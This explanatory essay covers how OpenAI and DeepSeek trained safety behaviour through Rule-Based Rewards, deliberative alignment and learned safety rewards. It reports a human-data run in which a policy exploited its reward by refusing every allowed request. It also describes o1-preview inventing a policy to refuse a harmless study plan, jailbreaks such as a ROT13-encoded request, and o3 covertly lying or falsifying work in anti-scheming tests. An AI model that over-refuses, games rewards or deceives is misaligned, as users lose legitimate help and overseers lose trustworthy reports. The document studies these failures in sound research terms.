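The method starts from a written content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which assigns each category a response type. The study's example covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and has three response types.

| Response type | Requests it applies to | Ideal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | Instructions for a crime, hateful content | A brief apology and a statement of inability to comply, with nothing added |
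| Soft refusal | A wish to die, or a request for methods of self-harm | An apology that acknowledges the user's feelings and encourages them to seek help, without giving methods |
| Comply | Classifying or summarising harmful material, ordinary requests | A complete and helpful answer |

For training, the researchers gathered about 6,700 conversations, each ending with a user message. Some of these messages asked for unsafe content, and others only came close to it. The researchers used automatic labelling to assign each prompt the type of response it called for. Human annotators who labelled the same prompts agreed with 90% of the hard-refusal labels and 85% of the comply labels, so the reward favoured full compliance on some prompts that a person would have handled differently.

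The car-theft question could fall under two of these types. If it is read as a request for advice on wrongdoing, the right response is the neutral refusal (C), and if it is read as a request for a factual account of crime, the right response is the overview with prevention advice (B). The operational steps (A) rank lowest in both cases, because an answer with disallowed content falls in the worst class for every response type.

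### Small questions for the grader

Mu and colleagues noticed that language models are better at specific classification tasks, such as detecting an apology, than at rating an answer against a long policy, so they broke the policies into 21 propositions. Some concern content ("disallowed content", "provides resources"), and many concern manner, such as whether the answer insults the user, cites a law or policy, or claims to have human emotions. Whether a proposition counts for or against an answer depends on the response type. Encouraging the user to seek professional help, for example, is required in a soft refusal but undesirable in a hard one.

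For each proposition, the grader gets a prompt containing a description of the relevant policy, a few worked examples and an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no". The reward uses the probabilities of those two words, so a mildly condescending answer might get 0.6 for "judgmental" and an openly scolding one 0.98. The grader was a helpful-only model, meaning it had no safety training. It labelled disallowed content more precisely than a safety-trained model, perhaps because a model trained to refuse is also reluctant to discuss such content.

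The researchers generated 518 varied answers with a language model and marked by hand which propositions were true of each. They then revised the grader's prompts over several rounds until its verdicts matched their own. Of the answers, 268 were for comply prompts, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals. The labels on these answers were the only human safety labels that went into the reward, whereas Sparrow had needed more than 14,000 dialogues.

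The propositions also combine into five classes:

- **Ideal:** the desired behaviour, with no disallowed content.
- **Minimum acceptable style:** the desired behaviour with some flaws of style.
- **Unacceptable:** the wrong behaviour, though logical and free of disallowed content.
- **Illogical:** a reply that does not follow from the conversation.
- **Disallowed:** an answer with disallowed content anywhere in it.

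The method estimates how likely an answer is to belong to a class by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and normalising across the five classes. An ideal hard refusal needs an apology, a statement of inability and no additional content. If the grader gives answer C probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.90 for these, their product is 0.84. The scolding refusal (D) belongs in the unacceptable class because a judgemental tone is enough to make an answer unacceptable.

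### Why the weights depend on the reward model

Each proposition probability and each class probability is a feature, written φᵢ. A hard-refusal prompt has 20 features, a soft-refusal prompt 23 and a comply prompt 18. The total reward for answer y to prompt x is

R_total(x, y) = R_helpful(x, y) + Σᵢ wᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

R_helpful is the score of a reward model trained only on human comparisons of helpfulness, and wᵢ is the weight of feature i. PPO then trains the policy on the total. Because the helpfulness and safety scores are added, a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh any safety penalty. OpenAI later addressed this weakness for GPT-5 by multiplying the two scores instead.

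R_helpful was trained on comparisons that included no unsafe requests. On prompts that call for a hard refusal, this reward model alone did not distinguish between perfect refusals, bad refusals and disallowed content. The weighted features have to rank these responses and, like the signal from GPT-4's grader, must be large enough to override R_helpful.

In one experiment, Mu and colleagues set the class weights by hand: +1 for ideal, +1/3 for minimum acceptable style, −1/3 for unacceptable or illogical answers, and −1 for disallowed content. They also tried weights ten times as large. Suppose the car-theft question calls for a hard refusal and the grader gives every class a probability of 0 or 1. The totals below use illustrative helpful-only scores.

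| Answer | Class | Helpful-only score | Total, hand-set weights | Total, weights × 2.25 | Total, weights × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, operational steps | Disallowed | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.25 | −8.0 |
| B, overview with prevention | Unacceptable | 1.5 | 1.17 | 0.75 | −1.83 |
| C, neutral refusal | Ideal | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 9.5 |

With the original weights, the refusal still scores below both other answers, even though the grader has classified all three correctly. With the weights multiplied by ten, it easily scores highest, but it leads B by more than 11 points, so differences in helpfulness hardly matter. Neither multiplier is right for every reward model, because another model's scores might span a range ten times as wide.

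Mu and colleagues therefore fitted the weights to the particular reward model they were going to use. The policies determine which of two answers to a prompt should rank higher. If y_a should beat y_b, the loss for the pair is

max(0, 1 + R_total(x, y_b) − R_total(x, y_a))

and fitting minimises its average over all pairs. This is a hinge loss: it is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1, and grows in proportion to any shortfall. With the original weights, the refusal's loss against B is 1 + 1.17 − 0.5, or 1.67. A multiplier of 2.25 is the smallest that brings the loss to zero for every pair in the table, and it puts the three answers exactly one point apart. The actual fit adjusts each weight separately, but for the same reason it has no incentive to make the safety part any stronger than the ranking requires. A small penalty on large weights also holds them down. OpenAI's explanation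 for this restraint is that the ordinary reward model can still give a strong signal on matters such as writing style.

OpenAI fitted the weights on synthetic examples of good and bad answers. For each training prompt that called for a hard refusal, a helpful-only model wrote one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one answer with the disallowed content. Automatic filters checked each answer for the intended traits, and the model wrote a new one if any were missing. OpenAI also used the perfect answers in SFT. Since there are so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough.

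Before starting reinforcement learning, the researchers could test the finished reward on held-out synthetic answers by counting how often it ranked a worse answer above the ideal one. With the largest grader, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for comply prompts. This check takes little compute and can catch a badly scaled reward before a training run.

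A less obvious problem with hand-set weights is that they don't alone determine how much influence each criterion has. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for rubric rewards in general. A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its "reward gain", the difference between the grader's average score for answers that meet the criterion and its average score for answers that don't. Suppose the grader's average score for "judgmental" is 0.95 for judgmental answers and 0.05 for others, while its average score for "helpful" is 0.7 for helpful answers and 0.4 for others. The gains are 0.9 and 0.3, so at equal weights "judgmental" has three times the influence of "helpful".

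Equalising the gains made the ranking less accurate in a test by Fan and colleagues, even though they used the true labels to do it. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the grader and probabilities as scores, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 74.6% to 71.7% on one dataset. One reason is that dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion. OpenAI's method fits the weights to the ranking itself and does not require equal gains, so it can give an unreliable proposition little weight.

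### The human-data run that refused everything

Mu and colleagues also trained models on human safety data to compare their method with ordinary practice. The annotators knew the policies and had labelled similar prompts for months. For each prompt, they sampled four answers and rated them from 1 to 7, following detailed instructions. A perfect hard refusal scored 7, a long-winded one scored lower, and an answer with disallowed content scored 1. The researchers turned the ratings into comparisons, which made up about 1% of the reward model's training data.

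The first model trained this way refused every comply prompt in the evaluation set, which gave it a "perfect" safety score. The instructions had asked for diverse answers but had not specified how many comply prompts should include a bad refusal, and only a third did. Across the safety data, refusals therefore appeared as the good answer three times as often as they appeared as the bad one, and the reward model scored an unnecessary refusal almost as high as a helpful answer. The policy learned to exploit this by refusing.

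The annotators had labelled the data correctly, but they rarely had an unnecessary refusal to mark as worse than a helpful answer, so the preference model had few such comparisons to learn from. The researchers repaired the data by replacing one of the weaker answers to every comply prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 they had written. They used the repaired data for all their reported human-data results.

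With Rule-Based Rewards, the balance of the comparison data matters much less. If the policy refuses an allowed request during training, the grader detects the refusal and the reward falls immediately. In the human-data run, OpenAI found these refusals only after PPO had finished.

### Results against human data

The main comparison used policies of about GPT-4's size, trained on a much reduced mix of data. Members of the research team judged responses to 283 prompts that called for compliance and 70 that called for a hard refusal, without knowing which model had written each response. The grader scored answers to 790 unsafe prompts that a moderation model had picked from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

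| Training | Answers without disallowed content, human evaluation | Allowed requests not refused, human evaluation | Answers without disallowed content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only data | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The model trained on human safety data was very safe, but it refused about 15% of the allowed requests. When asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, it apologised and declined, while the model trained with Rule-Based Rewards explained that the answer depends on things like the runner's skill. The Rule-Based Rewards model scored about one percentage point lower on helpfulness than the helpful-only model and gave fewer than half as many unsafe answers. Its scores on four general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language were close to those of the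 other two models.

Mu and colleagues summarize the human evaluation with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages. Rule-Based Rewards scored 97.1, human data 91.7 and helpful-only training 95.8. The score is a poor guide to which model is preferable because it treats refusing a baseball question as being as bad as giving a working bomb recipe. It therefore ranks the helpful-only model, which had no safety training, above the human-data model, which produced no disallowed content. The safety percentage in the human evaluation also makes every model look safer than it is, because it covers all the prompts and most of them were harmless.

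WildChat is a harder test of safety, and the model trained on human data did clearly better on it. About 4% of the answers from the model trained with Rule-Based Rewards contained disallowed content, roughly twenty times the rate for the human-data model. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta that was not used in training, rated 98.8% of the human-data model's answers safe, compared with 95.2% for the Rule-Based Rewards model. The human-data model was therefore the better choice for a developer worried mainly about dangerous content.

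That doesn't make human data the better method, because a developer can make Rule-Based Rewards more cautious by changing the weights. Mu and colleagues tried this with a medium-sized policy, trained with about 0.5% of the large one's compute. The table gives the automated results for several versions of the method.

| Training of the medium-sized policy | No disallowed content | Allowed requests not refused | Hard refusals in ideal style |
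|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only data | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Rule-Based Rewards, fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| No reward-model score on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| No synthetic examples in SFT | 95.8% | 88.8% | 61.7% |
| Synthetic examples in SFT, no rules in the reward | 89.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |

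In the study's appendix, the headings of the first two columns appear to be swapped for these rows. As printed, they would make the human-data model the least safe and the least prone to over-refusal, which contradicts the main text. The order used here matches the main text and the results for the large models.

With weights ten times the hand-set values, the policy was nearly as safe as the one trained on human data and refused about half as many allowed requests. This result is better evidence for the method than the F1 score. The policy trained on human data still used the ideal refusal style more reliably.

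The policy trained with the smaller hand-set weights rarely produced disallowed content, unlike in the worked example, where the operational steps scored higher than the refusal. It mostly avoided the harmful request but in the wrong style, perhaps because the helpful-only reward model favours longer answers and the safety signal was too weak to overcome that preference.

### What each part contributed

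Removing the reward model's score from the safety prompts raised over-refusals slightly and hardly changed safety. The rules alone were enough to teach the policy when and how to refuse, though the reward model still scored all the other prompts in this experiment. The table does not measure the quality of answers to allowed requests, which is what the reward model is for.

After SFT on the synthetic examples, 56% of the model's hard refusals were in the ideal style. Reinforcement learning with only the helpful-only reward then brought that down to zero, because the reward did not favor that style. Leaving out the synthetic examples but keeping the rule-based rewards did less damage, though the policy refused more allowed requests.

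Larger graders were much more accurate. Averaged over the propositions, accuracy on the 518 hand-labelled answers rose from 43.8% for the smallest grader to 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6% for successively larger ones. The smallest was right about insulting language only 2% of the time, presumably because it marked nearly every proposition as true and few of the answers were insulting.

Policies trained with small graders were about as safe as the others but over-refused more. This may be because the reward was less accurate on prompts the policy should comply with. In held-out tests with the smallest grader, the reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons for comply prompts, but only 5% for hard refusals. A weak grader can still teach a policy to refuse, but teaching it to help takes a better grader, since the grader has to identify when an answer is what the user needed.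 Refusal style worsened and then improved as grader size increased. Policies trained with the smallest graders learned to refuse well, those trained with mid-sized graders refused less but with poor style, and only the policy trained with the largest grader combined good style with less over-refusal.

A large grader is expensive to run on every sampled answer. Mu and colleagues estimated that, in the worst case, the whole process for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters would take 80 days on a single A100, a common data-centre chip, if GPT-4 did the grading through OpenAI's paid service. Human annotation also costs money, but a developer pays for each label once, whereas the grader has to judge new answers in every training run.

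The mix of prompts also affected the outcome. Raising the share of hard-refusal prompts relative to comply prompts made the policy safer but more prone to over-refusal. Soft refusals were poor at first, when there were about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as comply prompts. Making the numbers roughly equal improved the soft refusals without harming the other safety results.

### Changing the rules later

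When a reward model learned its safety standard from human comparisons, changing the standard meant relabelling them. Mu and colleagues tested how far their method avoids this by adding it to a reward model trained on outdated safety data. The policy trained with that reward model alone refused about 20% of allowed requests. Adding the rules, without relabelling the old comparisons, reduced this to about 9% and slightly improved safety. Adding them to the reward model trained on the team's current human data, again without relabelling, cut over-refusals from 25% to 8% but lowered safety by about three points.

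OpenAI says the method allows quick updates "without the need for extensive retraining". As with GPT-4's grader, this applies only to the reward, and the policy still has to go through reinforcement learning again. A new proposition also needs a new prompt and some hand-labelled answers to test it on.

Once the weights are explicit, a developer can also adjust them directly. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 rubric items and fitted weights for the 89 that mattered in their experiments. They fitted these weights to rankings made by the models they were training, guided by the constitution, whereas OpenAI had derived its target rankings from explicit rules. They then changed selected weights by hand and fine-tuned each model on the highest-scoring answers, without reinforcement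 learning. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful, while changing the weights on political argument had little effect on harmfulness. Gaebler and colleagues class OpenAI's method among those with hand-set weights, but OpenAI used such weights only as a comparison.

### Limits of easy questions

The automated evaluation reuses the grader's propositions. If the grader mistakes a sarcastic refusal for a polite one, training rewards the sarcasm and the evaluation then counts it as good style. Mu and colleagues used different prompts for evaluation and replaced the fitted weights with simple yes-or-no thresholds, but neither change removes errors that the grader makes consistently. The main comparison is better supported because people and outside classifiers also judged it, though the people were members of the team. The results for the medium-sized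 policy rely only on the automated measures.

The method also needs behaviour that splits into questions a grader can answer reliably, such as whether a response contains a short apology, rather than whether it is a good essay. Mu and colleagues suggest leaving qualities like coherence to a reward model trained on human judgements and using rules to catch simple faults such as slang. Even on their own list of questions, the largest grader was least reliable at judging whether an answer was complete and accurate, scoring 82.9% accuracy, compared with 99.2% for insulting language.

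Some behaviour can't be judged from a single answer. For example, sincere agreement with a user and flattery can produce identical text. To tell them apart, Gaebler and colleagues removed the user's opinion from the prompt, had the model answer again, and had the grader compare the two answers. Grading a proposition about flattery therefore requires extra answers for every answer graded.

Dual-use prompts remain as hard to handle as they were for Llama 2's tag and GPT-4's grader, because each prompt still has one response type, fixed in advance. If the car-theft question is assigned a hard refusal, the prevention advice in answer B counts as a fault. If it is assigned compliance, the reward favours the most complete answer without disallowed content, and only the grader's judgement on the disallowed-content proposition separates a careful overview from instructions for stealing a car. The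 example policy has a response type between refusal and compliance, but reserves it for users in distress.

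## A judge that reads the safety specification: OpenAI's o1 and o3

With Rule-Based Rewards, only the grader's prompts contained OpenAI's rules, so the policy had to learn the limits from the scores its answers received. In December 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which also trains the policy on the text of the safety specification. The grader, or judge, now reads the whole specification for the prompt's category instead of answering 21 small questions. OpenAI used the method for its o-series reasoning models, including o1 and o3.

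OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes over-refusal and successful jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) to two features of earlier training. Models had to answer immediately, however hard the case, and they had to infer the safety standard from labelled examples, even in Constitutional AI.

### From specification to training data

The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
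2. For each prompt in a set sorted by safety category, OpenAI puts the specification for that category into the system prompt, the text that precedes the user's message. The helpful-only model then writes a chain of thought and an answer.
3. A judge that also has the specification scores the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
4. OpenAI deletes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples.
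5. In reinforcement learning, the same judge scores the policy's answers.

Steps 2 and 4 amount to what researchers call context distillation. Let x be the prompt, S the specification for its category, z the chain of thought and y the answer. The helpful-only model samples z and y from π_base(z, y | S, x). Fine-tuning then minimises

−log π(z, y | x)

The second expression omits S, so the policy has to reproduce the relevant rules from memory to make the same reasoning likely. For the car-theft question, the helpful-only model might read that general information about crime is allowed but instructions are not, cite that rule in its chain of thought, and write the overview with prevention advice (answer B). The training example would contain the question, the reasoning and answer B, but not the specification.

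*STAR-1* (2025), an open imitation of this data stage, uses eight safety categories, each with a policy text based on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. GPT-4o sorted the instructions into categories, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for 41,000 combinations of instruction, category and policy text.

OpenAI needed no human-written or human-labelled answers, though people still had to write the specification. In the paper's introduction, reproduced with a Chinese translation in *LLMs之o3*, OpenAI argues that fewer people will be qualified to label answers as models improve, so human expertise should go into evaluation instead.

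OpenAI published a chain of thought from o1 that shows the intended result. A user asks how a pornographic website can take payments that the police can't trace. The request is in ROT13, a code that shifts each letter by 13 places, and the user tells the model to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message. In the chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, notes that the encoding is probably a trick and refers to the rule on facilitating wrongdoing. It then refuses in one sentence.

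A model can also recall its rules incorrectly. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) describes a monitor that searched the model's reasoning for signs of deception. Among 102,443 answers from o1-preview, an early version of o1, the monitor flagged 91 (fewer than one in a thousand) in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information because of it. In one published example, a user wanted a study plan for what was apparently an application to a Chinese university. In its chain of thought, the model went from universities' warnings about cheating to the conclusion "It's doping", and it refused. This kind of over-refusal is to be expected from a model that must remember its rules.

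### One score for the whole specification

The safety reward in step 5 can be written as J(S, x, y), the judge's score for answer y given the specification S and the prompt x. It replaces the weighted sum of features in Rule-Based Rewards. During reinforcement learning, the judge scores the answer but not the chain of thought.

This departs from the approach of Mu and colleagues, who split their rules into propositions so that the grader would not have to rate answers against a long policy. The most likely justification is that a model able to reason before it scores can do the splitting itself. It can check for disallowed content, then for tone, and skip questions that don't matter for the prompt. The 2023 GPT-4 grader could not do this because it had to give its verdict before writing any explanation.

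A study of open models suggests that reasoning ability matters for using a long text of rules. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, put detailed rules for all their safety categories into the prompts of three models and attacked them with PAIR, an automated method for finding jailbreaks. With these rules, the attack's success rate rose from 44% to 78% for LLaMA-3-8B and from 34% to 59% for LLaMA-3-70B, which are not reasoning models, but fell from 84% to 56% for Deepthought-8B, which is. The study covered only three models, and they were answering users rather than judging answers, though both tasks require applying a long document to a particular case. A direct test would run a whole-specification judge and a proposition grader on the same hand-labelled answers.

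The change helps most with dual-use prompts, because they no longer need a response type fixed in advance. For the car-theft question, a judge that reads the specification can score answer B highly because the specification permits general information. It can also use the specification to mark down A for giving operational steps and C for refusing unnecessarily. OpenAI says the method let it define the boundaries between compliance, refusal and partial help in more detail than before. The specification still includes fixed refusal styles, and o1's reply to the ROT13 request follows the one for hard refusals. Prompts also still need a category, so if one is mislabeled, the judge may be given the wrong rules.

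However, a single score is harder to inspect. When Mu and colleagues' reward ranked a bad answer too high, they could see which proposition the grader had misjudged and rewrite that proposition's prompt. When a judge that reads the whole specification makes the same mistake, it may have missed a clause or given it too little weight, and the score does not show which.

### Results on jailbreaks and harmless prompts

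OpenAI's main evidence comes from two public benchmarks. StrongREJECT combines forbidden requests with known jailbreak techniques. OpenAI's measure, goodness@0.1, counts only the 10% of techniques that work best on each prompt. If there were 30 techniques, the score for a prompt would depend only on the three most damaging ones. XSTest consists of harmless prompts that look alarming, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", and measures how often the model complies.

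The table combines results from three system cards, for o1, o3-mini (OpenAI, 2025), and o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, is the comparison in the first two. Higher is better throughout.

| System card | Test | GPT-4o | o-series models |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | XSTest | 92.4% | o1 94%, o1-mini 94.8%, o1-preview 97.6% |
| o1, December 2024 | OpenAI's harder set of disallowed requests, share without unsafe output | 71.3% | o1 92%, o1-mini 93.2%, o1-preview 93.4% |
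| o3-mini, January 2025 | StrongREJECT, goodness@0.1 | 37% | o1-mini 72%, o3-mini 73% |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | XSTest | 88% | o1-mini 95%, o3-mini 88% |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | StrongREJECT, share without unsafe output | not included | o1 97%, o3 97%, o4-mini 96% |

The StrongREJECT figures of 73% and 97% come from different measures, so they do not show an improvement between January and April. Comparisons are safest within a single system card, because OpenAI tested the latest version of each live model and GPT-4o's scores changed between cards.

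Resistance to known jailbreaks improved a great deal, usually without more over-refusal. GPT-4o complied with 48% of harmless prompts that combined text and images, and o1 with 96%, while the share of answers without unsafe output on text-and-image prompts fell from 99% to 96%. But o3-mini did no better than GPT-4o on XSTest, which measures over-refusal. In April 2025, o3 and o4-mini complied with 84% and 81% of the harmless prompts in OpenAI's standard test, slightly fewer than o1 at 86%.

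The difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models was smaller with human attackers than on StrongREJECT. In a public contest run with the company Gray Swan, attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time against GPT-4o, 3.6% against a near-final o3-mini and 1.9% against o1. StrongREJECT uses techniques from earlier literature, which were developed against models that did not reason about a specification, while contestants can adapt to the model they are attacking. The contest also counted an attack only if it passed two automatic checks for harmful content, so its percentages are not comparable with the benchmark's.

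In a separate comparison, expert testers chatted with anonymised models and judged o1's answers safer than GPT-4o's in 72% of match-ups. Other raters did so in about 82%. Refusals must explain some of this preference, since o1 declined 63.5% of the testers' queries and GPT-4o declined 34.2%. OpenAI points out that not all of the queries should have been refused.

None of these tests isolates the effect of deliberative alignment. o1 had far more training in reasoning of every kind than GPT-4o, and it also inherited OpenAI's earlier safety measures. GPT-5 has since received a different safety reward, so the figures show how models from 2024 and 2025 performed.

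### What each stage contributed

OpenAI's ablations, which left out parts of the training, separate the effects of the two stages. The paper concludes that SFT on the reasoning gives the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning on the final answers then refines its safety reasoning. This fits how the stages work. Without SFT, a policy would rarely cite the specification by chance, so reinforcement learning would have little to reward, as with refusal styles in GPT-4's training.

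Jin and colleagues supply figures from small open models, though for a different reward. They used 500 harmful requests and compared imitation of safe reasoning with reinforcement learning. Their method, called case-augmented deliberative alignment, gives these rewards:

- −1 if the policy complies with the request,
- 0 if it refuses without any reasoning,
- +1 if it refuses after writing some reasoning.

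This method does not use a judge that reads a specification. The researchers considered using a judge to assess the reasoning but found that the reasoning was generally sound whenever the refusal was correct. For LLaMA-3-8B, the success rate of PAIR attacks on StrongREJECT requests fell from 44.4% to 30.5% with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and to 20.4% with reinforcement learning. Compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts fell from 88.0% to 85.2% with SFT but rose to 89.1% with reinforcement learning.

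The last figure is surprising, because this reward never penalises an unnecessary refusal. If the car-theft question were in the training set, answer B would get −1 and any refusal with some reasoning would get the full reward. Jin and colleagues attribute the result to the KL penalty and the higher reward for reasoned refusals. The policy also trained on only 500 prompts, once each, so it had little time to learn to refuse everything. A longer run with the same reward might well do worse.

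### Long rules or short rules with cases

Jin and colleagues mainly object that the detailed rules in OpenAI's approach make models rigid. They give the example of an instructor who wants students to attack a simple website that the class hosts. A model following a rule against generating cyberattacks would probably refuse to help, although the exercise is harmless. They propose using a short general principle instead, such as respecting social norms and the law, together with cases that show how to apply it, similar to legal precedent.

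Putting the long rules into the prompt made all three models less helpful on XSTest. The models fixated on words like "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. The short rules with cases protected better against harmful requests and jailbreaks than the long rules, but the LLaMA models remained vulnerable. The PAIR jailbreak succeeded against LLaMA-3-8B 72% of the time with cases in the prompt, compared with 44% with no safety instructions. For that model, the instruction to reason about safety did more harm than the choice between rules and cases.

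The training experiments are closer to what OpenAI did. The table gives the success rate of PAIR on StrongREJECT requests, so lower is better.

| Training | LLaMA-3-8B | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4% | 84.0% |
| SFT on bare refusals | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| SFT on reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0% | 79.9% |
| SFT on reasoning from short rules and cases | 30.5% | 78.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with short rules and cases | 20.4% | 76.2% |

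Cases worked better than detailed rules for both models, though only by about one point for Deepthought-8B. Bare refusals protected that model far better than any kind of reasoning, but made it much less helpful.

These results are a good reason not to expect o1's safety from a small model trained with only the first half of OpenAI's method. They are weaker evidence against the full method, because the detailed-rules version used only 500 examples, all of them harmful requests, and had no reinforcement learning with a judge that could penalise rigid refusals. Jin and colleagues also never trained a detailed-rules model with their own reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much of the final gain came from the cases. A developer could also put cases in the specification itself, where both the policy and the judge would read them.

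### Unsafe answers that survive training

A model can learn to reason about safety and still give the unsafe answer it would have given before. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, had seven open reasoning models write safety reasoning and trained six smaller models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate it. They sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many of the requests that had received an unsafe answer, more than half of the sampled answers were safe, which shows that the models had learned the safe behaviour but did not produce it reliably.

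Pathmanathan and Huang also passed each answer through the model as it was before and after safety training and compared the internal representations of the last token. The two representations were more similar for unsafe answers than for safe ones, which suggests that the unsafe answers were remnants of the old behaviour. Sampling eight answers and returning the one with the lowest similarity reduced attack success by an average of 28.2% on DAN, 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongREJECT, all jailbreak benchmarks. After a further stage of GRPO, this method still reduced attack success by 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%, so reinforcement learning had not removed the remnants.

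They describe the loss of general ability as minimal, but the averages they report fell by 7.6% on a mathematics benchmark and 11.4% on a test of general knowledge. Sampling eight answers to every request also takes a lot of compute.

Their students differ from o1 in ways that could explain part of the result. The students imitated reasoning from other models, whereas o1 learned from its own. Their training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, and the reward came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, instead of a judge with the specification. Still, OpenAI starts from a model trained to be helpful without any safety data, so that model has plenty of unsafe behaviour that could survive. Sampling several responses to the same harmful request would be a sensible check on any model trained this way, because a user can press "regenerate".

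### Models judging models by written rules

A model writes the training examples, and a judge model filters them and later supplies the reward, with no person scoring answers in the training loop. If the judge treats only numbered steps as "instructions for committing a crime", it will keep examples that give the steps in prose and then reward the policy for doing the same. People who evaluate the finished model may catch the mistake, but only if they can recognise it in the answers.

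Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* argues that the loop is less absurd than it looks, because knowing a rule is different from acting on it. The occultist Aleister Crowley once trained himself to stop saying "I" by cutting himself with a razor at every lapse, which worked because he could tell when he had said it. Similarly, o1 can understand a set of rules, and training only has to bring its behaviour into line. This is a good answer when the judge reads the rule correctly, but it doesn't help with the flowing-prose example, where the judge misreads the rule.

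A model trained to avoid breaking written rules may also be only as safe as those rules. A specification about crime, hate speech and self-harm barely covers a model that deceives its developer. OpenAI's paper concedes that more capable models might develop goals their developers did not intend, and argues that training models to follow today's policies precisely is practice for cases where more is at stake.

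In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, researchers later extended the method to deception by training o3 and o4-mini on a specification against covert actions such as lying, falsifying work or hiding broken rules. These actions fell sharply across a broad set of tests but did not disappear, and part of the fall probably came from the models recognising that they were being tested. Hidden goals could persist, and later training for capability removed some of the benefit. The method can therefore teach rules about honesty as well as content, but good test results are harder to trust when the rule concerns what a model does unobserved.

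### Changing the specification

Like GPT-4's grader, the judge applies an edited rule to the next answer it grades. The policy model is harder to update because it has memorised the old text. If a developer decides to allow general information about car theft, the old prohibition may still appear in the policy model's reasoning until new training displaces it. The developer therefore has to generate and filter new examples and repeat both SFT and reinforcement learning. When OpenAI adopted the method for the o-series, it had to change the format of its refusal policies and produce new safety data. It also added a refusal behaviour for political persuasion.

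All of this is still cheaper than collecting human comparisons again, since models do the writing and the scoring. A classifier that reads the content policy each time it runs, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard of October 2025, doesn't rely on an outdated memory of the policy, but it labels content rather than answering users.

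## A learned safety model beside verifiable rewards: DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, a month after OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on competition mathematics, but DeepSeek used an older method for safety training. During reinforcement learning, it scored responses with a learned safety model, as Meta had for Llama 2, whereas OpenAI used a judge model that was given a written specification. DeepSeek did not apply its safety model to mathematics and code.

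### Two stages of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with verifiable rewards alone and no supervised fine-tuning. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1 itself, the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* describes four steps:

1. SFT on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
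2. A first stage of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 contain reasoning, mostly sampled from the model of step 2 and filtered for correct answers. The rest cover tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation.
4. A second stage of reinforcement learning, which adds general prompts and, with them, the safety reward.

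The reward in the second stage is a sum:

Reward = Reward_reasoning + Reward_general + Reward_language

The reasoning term is a programmatic score for accuracy and format on mathematics, code, multiple-choice science questions, and logic puzzles. The general term is a reward model's score plus a format score. The sum describes a mixed batch of prompts, so each prompt should receive only one of the two terms.

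The language term applies to every prompt. It is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language, so a chain of 1,000 words with 50 in the wrong language scores 0.95. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, this term kept the language stable but made coding slightly worse. DeepSeek used it anyway because people find the result easier to read.

### One label per answer

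The safety reward model learned from 106,000 prompts with model-written answers, each labelled safe or unsafe under predefined guidelines. Guo and colleagues do not publish the guidelines or state whether people or a model applied them. The training was pointwise, meaning that the model learned from one answer at a time instead of from pairs. (An appendix describes the safety data as ranked answers, but the main text is more specific and gives a formula with a single answer as input.)

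The paper does not specify the loss function. The usual choice for such labels is −log p for a safe answer and −log(1 − p) for an unsafe one, where p is the model's estimate of the probability that the answer is safe. If the operational steps (answer A) are labeled unsafe, the loss is 0.05 when p is 0.05 and 2.30 when p is 0.90.

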